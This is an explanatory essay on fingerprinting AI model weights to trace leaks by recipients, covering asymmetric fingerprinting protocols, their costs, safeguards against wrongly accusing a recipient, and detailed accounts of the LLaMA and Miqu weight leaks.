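*ZK-Trace* states that its scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the server, which holds every copy it issues, from a leak of the same copy by the recipient. Committing to the codewords in advance prevents the server from swapping them later, but a dishonest server could still write the recipient's registered codeword into a new copy and leak that.

A signed receipt shows that the laboratory received a particular file, but someone else could also have had it. ZK-Trace also gives each recipient a secret credential and lets the recipient prove that it holds the credential without revealing it. This proof confirms the recipient's identity in a dispute but not its innocence, because a guilty recipient would have a valid credential too.

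Cryptographers proposed a different remedy in 1996, called asymmetric fingerprinting, in which only the recipient ever has the finished copy. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) explains that the distributor can then convince an outside arbiter that a leaked copy belonged to that recipient. The arbiter can trust this evidence because the distributor could not have made the copy alone.

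Buyer-seller protocols put this into practice with a form of encryption that allows addition. Anyone can combine two encrypted numbers to get an encryption of their sum, without learning either number. A protocol for model weights might work as follows:

1. A certifying body generates a secret list of small changes for the recipient, encrypts them with the recipient's public key, signs the list and sends it to the distributor.
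2. The distributor shuffles the encrypted changes, so that the recipient won't know which weight each one will alter.
3. The distributor encrypts the weights with the same key and adds the changes. A weight of 0.50 and a change of 0.01 become an encrypted 0.51, but the distributor sees neither the 0.01 nor the 0.51.
4. The recipient decrypts the result and has a working, marked copy.

The distributor also adds an ordinary mark that it can read by itself. After a leak, it uses that mark to find the recipient and then asks a judge to check for the secret changes. If the distributor made a false copy to frame the laboratory, the copy would contain the ordinary mark but not the secret changes.

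Some protocols require the accused to take part in the trial. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi point out this drawback in an earlier anonymous scheme, where an accused buyer had to participate to deny the charge. This would be a problem if, say, a licensee had gone out of business. Their alternative, direct non-repudiation, lets the distributor convince an arbiter using only the evidence it already holds.

Tardos codes made these protocols more practical because earlier collusion-resistant codes were too long. However, according to *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*, the older protocols cannot use Tardos codes directly, because the distributor must keep the biases secret without learning the codeword drawn from them. One solution works like drawing cards. For a position with a bias of 0.1, the distributor prepares 100 encrypted cards, ten of which contain a 1. The recipient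 draws one card without seeing the others, and the distributor doesn't learn which one.

Another approach, client-side embedding, adds the mark when the recipient decrypts the file. For example, the distributor disguises a weight of 0.50 by adding 3.20 and sends everyone 3.70. The laboratory's key subtracts 3.19, which leaves 0.51, while the hospital's subtracts 3.21, which leaves 0.49. In *TTP-free asymmetric fingerprinting protocol based on client side embedding* (2014), Bianchi and Piva combine this approach with asymmetric fingerprinting without needing a trusted third party. In *Anticollusion solutions for asymmetric fingerprinting protocols based on client side embedding*, Bianchi, Piva and Shullani propose two ways to make such a protocol resist collusion, one of which gives each client a Tardos code.

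### Whether this is practical for model weights

Encrypting a whole model this way would make it much larger. In a typical system that allows addition, each encrypted number might take up 512 bytes, compared with two bytes for an ordinary weight. Unless several weights were packed into each encrypted number, a 70-billion-weight model would grow from 140 gigabytes to about 36 terabytes per recipient.

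The distributor could instead encrypt only the weights that carry the mark. A million weights are enough for the 1,315-position code against two colluders, and would add about 512 megabytes to a 140-gigabyte download. But recipients would then know which weights carry the mark, and could damage it by adding noise to those weights or training them further.

Client-side embedding suits large models better in one respect, because everyone downloads the same disguised file, which a delivery network can cache, and only the keys differ. But the keys must be large or cleverly constructed to stop recipients from working out the disguise and removing it along with the mark.

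Either method works best for marks that are small additions to the weights. BlackCATT and the trigger schemes for language models instead train each copy to respond in a particular way, and training a large model under encryption would be far too slow. The distributor also never sees the finished copy, so it can't run safety tests on it. It could require proof that the secret changes are small, and test other copies with random changes of the same size.

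It may be easier to use a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs a program while hiding the data from the machine's owner. The enclave could make the laboratory's copy, encrypt it for the laboratory and delete the unencrypted version. The distributor and the laboratory would both have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and check the program, but the enclave could handle any kind of mark and run the safety tests before encrypting the copy.

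None of these methods protects a recipient whose copy is stolen. They prevent the distributor from leaking a marked copy. In the example above, that would leave three explanations instead of four and raise the probability that the custodian leaked it only from 20 to 22 per cent.

### Before naming anyone

A distributor can reduce the risk of blaming an innocent recipient by taking the following steps:

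1. **Check that the statistical evidence is complete.** ZK-Trace calls a score above the threshold an "uncertified lead" if the calculated risk exceeds the budget. Such a lead can justify looking at logs, but not an accusation.
2. **Set an error budget for all investigations together.** To keep the total risk below one in a thousand over 20 investigations, each one can have a limit of one in 20,000. With 1,000 recipients, this raises the approximate Tardos threshold by only about 10 per cent.
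3. **Repeat the reading on models that nobody leaked.** These should include unrelated models and, for trigger marks, merged copies that the distributor has pruned and retrained.
4. **Investigate the distributor first.** An outsider should check who had access to the master copy, the marked copies and the registry, and whether staff deleted the laboratory's file after delivery.
5. **Contact the recipient privately.** The laboratory needs time to preserve its logs, look for a break-in and have its own expert repeat the reading. The distributor can give a neutral examiner the full codebook and show the laboratory only its own codeword, so that nobody can use the others for framing.
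6. **Look for changes that only one suspect could have made.** If the leaked model reproduces text from the laboratory's unpublished training data, the copy probably passed through the laboratory. An unaltered file could have come from either side.
7. **Match the response to what the evidence supports.** At 90 per cent confidence that the copy left the laboratory, the distributor could reasonably withhold the next release until the laboratory explains what happened. At 20 per cent confidence in the custodian's guilt, naming the custodian would be wrong four times out of five.

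## What marking did and could have done in the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

RAND counted two leaks, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model that circulated as Miqu in 2024. Both seem to have started with a copy that the developer had issued to an outsider. They are the closest thing to a field test of recipient marks, but a weak one, because Meta had apparently put no marks in its weights and Mistral mentioned a watermark without explaining what it could identify.

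### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, attributes the company's caution about access to its experience with Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts. Meta had released Galactica three months earlier and shut it down after three days of criticism, partly because it cited research papers that didn't exist. Researchers had to apply for LLaMA, and Meta offered no commercial licence. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could have the model.

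Successful applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download. They followed the instructions in the *LLaMA* code repository and pasted the link into a short script, which fetched the files from Meta's server.

About a week after applications opened, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Downloaders pass pieces of a torrent to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives the date as 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says a user called "llamanon" posted it on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, and mentions only the smallest and largest models. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save the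 company bandwidth. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents were soon circulating.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge what happened next. He began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and grew impatient. He looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download link that still worked. Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had apparently shared it by accident. Presser used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta, then posted about it online. Meta shut the link off within two hours.

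At about two in the morning, Presser began copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. The mirror was ready 90 minutes later. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers. The company wouldn't answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin. It also said it would continue its open research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*).

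Meanwhile, Meta was asking websites to remove the model. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, named Presser's repository, which offered the download script. The notice alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. This did not affect the torrents, which did not depend on GitHub.

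In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and what it had done to track the model and take it down, but not who had leaked it.

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July, free for research and commercial use.

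### What the link could tell Meta

Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker by searching its list of issued links for the one in the torrent. This was an inference, since he had no access to Meta's records. It depends on Meta having given each applicant a different link, which Presser assumed in his notes from the time.

Meta could have shut the link down quickly without knowing whose it was, because Presser had published it. A single link shared by all the approved researchers is less likely, though, because disabling it would have locked out anyone who hadn't finished downloading. Meta's later download instructions give each link a limit of 24 hours or five downloads, so by then the company must have been tracking links separately.

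If each recipient had their own download link in 2023, Meta probably had better evidence than a recipient mark would have given it. A mark identifies the recipient of a copy, but server logs for a link can also show when somebody used it and from which network address. The most useful entries would be those from before the torrent appeared, when the recipient was probably the only person using the link. After Presser's announcement, the logs would have filled with downloads by strangers.

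Oddly, the link still worked when Presser found it. His notes suggest he found it on 4 or 5 March, so if Analytics India Magazine is right about the time of the 4chan post, the link had been public for at least a day and a half. Either nobody at Meta had looked through the torrent's small files or the company had left the link open on purpose.

Even an individual link would only have identified the person who applied for access. That person might have shared the folder with a colleague who posted it, or somebody might have applied under someone else's name. The script is also a plain text file, so a leaker who had seen another researcher's email could have replaced one link with the other in seconds. Nothing suggests that this happened with LLaMA, but a link alone would be weak grounds for a public accusation.

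No such accusation by Meta became public. Goldman's account of the leak names no one, and the only identity in the press reports is the 4chan username.

### The reported identifier in the model

Analytics India Magazine reported, without giving a source, that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", which Meta had put there to catch leakers. If this were true, LLaMA would be an early example of a recipient mark in the weights of a large language model.

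Presser's account suggests a simpler explanation. Meta's download script has an empty space at the top for the link from the email. The leaker pasted the link in, ran the script, and apparently shared the whole folder with the script still inside. People who heard that the torrent contained something unique to the leaker could easily have assumed it was in the model.

One way to test the claim is to compare copies from different recipients. If all the recipients got identical files, the weights can't have contained recipient marks. The published evidence points that way but isn't conclusive:

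- Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched. If he compared the files byte for byte, and his official copy came from another recipient's link, this settles the matter. The Verge did not report his method. If he only compared the models' answers, functionally equivalent copies would have matched too.
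- Presser found that the files from the leaker's link were identical to those in the torrent. This confirms where the torrent came from, but both sets belonged to the same recipient.
- Meta's script checks each file against a list of checksums. It downloads the list through the recipient's own link, however, so Meta could have sent every recipient a different model and a list to match.
- The open-source project llama.cpp, which lets people run LLaMA on ordinary computers, added a script for checking the files against known checksums (llama.cpp's *scripts : platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums*). One list could serve everyone only if the files were the same, but many users probably had the leaked copy.

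Together, these make it likely that Meta sent everyone the same files, and that the "identifier" was the link.

### Whether a mark would have deterred the leaker

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, proposed in its newsletter that spring that developers learn from film screeners and either encrypt the weights or identify each copy by hiding undetectable "Trojans" in it, which are much the same as triggers. Encryption would protect a copy from someone who intercepted it, but recipients have to decrypt the weights to use them and could then leak the decrypted file.

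Telling LLaMA recipients that their copies were marked might have discouraged some of them from leaking the model. But the person who leaked it had applied for it by name and received a link by email, and leaked it anyway. They also left the link in the folder, which suggests they weren't thinking about being caught. A warning in the licence about hidden marks might have made them reconsider, or only made them more careful.

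Deterrence also depends on what happens to leakers who are caught. Suppose a developer identifies nine leakers in ten but acts against only one in ten of those. A leaker then has a 9 per cent chance of facing consequences. A mark that identified every leaker would raise this to 10 per cent, whereas acting against every identified leaker would raise it to 90 per cent.

Presser argued that Meta would risk its reputation among machine learning researchers if it pursued people for using a model that it advertised as open. He was talking about people who downloaded the leaked files. Meta would have had a much stronger case against the person who broke its terms by posting them, but a company that wants academics to use its models may still hesitate to sue an academic.

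### What a mark would have added to the link

As the leak actually happened, a mark would only have confirmed what the link already suggested. It would have been more useful against a leaker who took some trouble:

| What the leaker does | What the link reveals | What a mark in the weights reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the whole folder, as in 2023 | The recipient | The same recipient |
| Deletes the script before sharing | Nothing | The recipient |
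| Replaces the link with somebody else's | The wrong recipient | The right recipient |
| Deletes the script, then reorders and rescales the weights | Nothing | Nothing, if the mark consists of the weights' arrangement |
| Deletes the script and averages two recipients' copies | Nothing | At least one of the two, if the mark carries a suitable traitor-tracing code |

The second row is the best argument for marking the weights. Deleting a text file takes no skill, and it would have left Meta with only a list of everyone who had downloaded LLaMA by 2 March. If that list had 1,000 names, the download records would have been almost useless, but a readable mark would have narrowed it to one name.

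The fourth row is the best argument against relying on it. Researchers at Meta and Inria tested marks of this kind on LLaMA in October 2023, seven months after the leak. If Meta had used them in February, a leaker who understood the idea could have erased them. Meta could still have shown that the model was its own, but nobody doubted that. A mark designed to survive rewriting would have worked better.

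Few people in March 2023 would have known how to remove such a mark, but recipients would soon have discovered that there was one, possibly within days. People who run large models routinely compare checksums, and those of the marked copies would have differed.

Meta could have marked each recipient's copy of the four models, about 118 billion weights in total, in about four and a half minutes on one machine. This assumes all three of the rewrites from Fernandez and colleagues, at the speed they reported for their largest model. Delivery would have been slower, because Meta could not have reused one recipient's 235 gigabytes for anyone else. An early version of Presser's notes records a complete download at about 200 megabytes per second.

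Meta would have had to mark all four models, since a leaker might have posted only one. If a leaker had posted all four, the marks would have corroborated one another, much as seven films did in the Caridi case.

### Punishing the leaker and containing the leak

There is no public sign that Meta punished anyone, or that a lack of evidence stopped it from doing so. With only the link, Meta could have privately asked the recipient for an explanation, complained to their university or employer, or refused them further access. A mark would have mattered more if the recipient had denied everything and the dispute had gone to court. The recipient could have argued that somebody else had typed the link into the script, but would have found it harder to explain a matching mark spread across billions of weights.

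The threat of refusing access stopped being effective in July anyway, when Meta offered Llama 2 to almost everybody. A recipient Meta had excluded in March could then have asked a friend for a legitimate copy of a better model.

A mark could not have slowed the spread, but better control of the download link could have slowed it slightly. If the link had expired after the recipient's first complete download, Presser would have had to finish the torrent before making his mirror. He estimated that this would have taken six hours once more people were sharing it, compared with 19 minutes from Meta's server. The five-download limit that Meta later adopted would also have stopped many people from using one person's link. But the torrent would have kept spreading, and somebody else with a fast connection would probably have set up a mirror.

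Meta also did not need a recipient mark for its takedown requests, because it only had to show that the files or scripts gave access to LLaMA, regardless of who had leaked them.

Recipient marks might have helped Meta tell leaked copies from authorised ones, which is impossible when everyone has the same file. If a laboratory that had never applied for access had been using a copy marked for somebody else, Meta would have known that it got the copy without approval. But every copy from the torrent would have had the same mark, so Meta could not have used it to trace who passed the model to whom after the original leak.

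### The decision to release Llama 2 openly

Goldman's history gives a more complicated picture of why Meta opened its models than the claim that the leak forced it to. One commenter in a later Hugging Face discussion claimed that Llama 2 "wouldn't exist" without the leak.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had wanted the company to share its AI research since before he joined in 2013. He and Joelle Pineau, who headed Meta's research laboratory, argued for an open release of Llama 2, saying outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply. Other executives worried about how the company would charge for it and about its liability if someone used it for hacking. The leak added evidence of demand. Developers wrote to LeCun, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer asking Meta to open the model, and the leaders debated it in weekly calls before Zuckerberg made the final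 decision.

Identifying the leaker would not have changed what those developers wanted or the fact that Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI, but it might have made restricted access seem more workable. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to keep LLaMA behind closed doors to Swiss cheese. He might have had a better opinion of the method if Meta had been able to trace the leak to one recipient and close that gap. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, warned in The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics. Publicly tracing it to one person might have spared the others some suspicion. These effects would probably have been small compared with the commercial arguments for openness.

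Meta's instructions for Llama 2 still required users to accept a licence, request access and wait for a signed link by email, so the company continued to keep a list of recipients after it stopped restricting the model to researchers. Such a list can show who asked for a model, but it is little help in tracing a copy when anyone can ask for one.

### What Mistral's watermark did in the Miqu leak

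Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people soon guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantised", after the French AI company. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company often released models by torrent with little explanation.

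Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Those two words in brackets are the only public evidence about the watermark, and they fit at least three arrangements. Each customer's copy might have had its own recipient mark, all the copies might have had the same ownership watermark, or the watermark might have been in the text the model produced, so that Mistral could recognise its output. Mensch did not say which it was, or whether the watermark had led him to the customer.

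Mensch knew that the leaker was an employee of a customer, whereas a recipient mark could at most have identified the customer. Mistral must have learned about the employee in some other way, perhaps from the customer's logs or a confession. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which suggests that somebody had explained the motive to him, though he may just have been making light of the leak.

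Mistral also had fewer suspects than Meta. If it had ten early customers, say, it could have phoned them all in an afternoon. Delivery records might have narrowed the search further if only some customers had received a quantised version. Marking ten copies would have been easy, since four binary symbols are enough to tell them apart, but it would also have been less necessary.

It is also unclear who quantised the model. If Mistral issued it in that form and made each customer's copy different, a checksum might have been enough to identify the customer. If the employee quantised it, the watermark would have had to survive the rounding. Another user soon published an "unquantised" version of Miqu, but this conversion should not have damaged a mark in the weights any further.

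Whether the watermark deterred anyone is equally hard to judge. It did not stop this employee, who may not have known about it. By mentioning it afterwards, Mensch warned every other customer that their copies might be traceable. The warning was free and would have had some effect even if every copy carried the same watermark.

Neither the customer's name nor what happened to the employee is public. Mistral seems to have made no attempt to contain the file. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get the model removed. When one user asked Hugging Face to take it down, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that Mistral didn't seem to mind. One promised to upload it again if it disappeared,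 and another planned to share it by torrent, so a takedown would probably have achieved as little as Meta's did.

### The two leaks compared

| | LLaMA, March 2023 | Miqu, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had copies | Approved researchers, in numbers that Meta did not announce | A few early-access customers |
| What could identify the source | A download link, probably unique to one recipient | A watermark of unknown type, delivery records, or the customer's own inquiries |
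| Was there a recipient mark in the weights? | Probably not | Unknown |
| Whom the developer blamed publicly | Nobody | An unnamed employee of an unnamed customer |
| Known penalty | None | None |
| Attempt to contain the file | Link shut off, takedown requests | None apparent |

Mistral said more about the source of its leak than Meta did, but that doesn't show that its watermark worked better than Meta's link. Meta may have known who the recipient was and kept quiet, and Mistral may have found its leaker without the watermark, for example by making phone calls.

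The companies also had different things to lose. Meta had told researchers, and later had to tell senators, that it was controlling access to LLaMA. Mistral's leaked model was an old one that it had already improved on, and the leak gave the company a week of flattering publicity. A developer in Mistral's position has little reason to publish the evidence against a customer it hopes to keep.

Neither leak tested a recipient mark against someone who was trying to remove it. The LLaMA leaker left a link in plain view. The Miqu leaker used a pseudonym, but no public evidence shows that they tampered with the watermark.

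It isn't clear whether any developer traced a leak of restricted weights to a recipient in 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed thefts, but that finding appears to leave out leaks by legitimate recipients. A developer could also have traced a leak and resolved it privately. The details of the Caridi case became public largely because the FBI and two film studios took it to court, and neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have gone to court over its leak.
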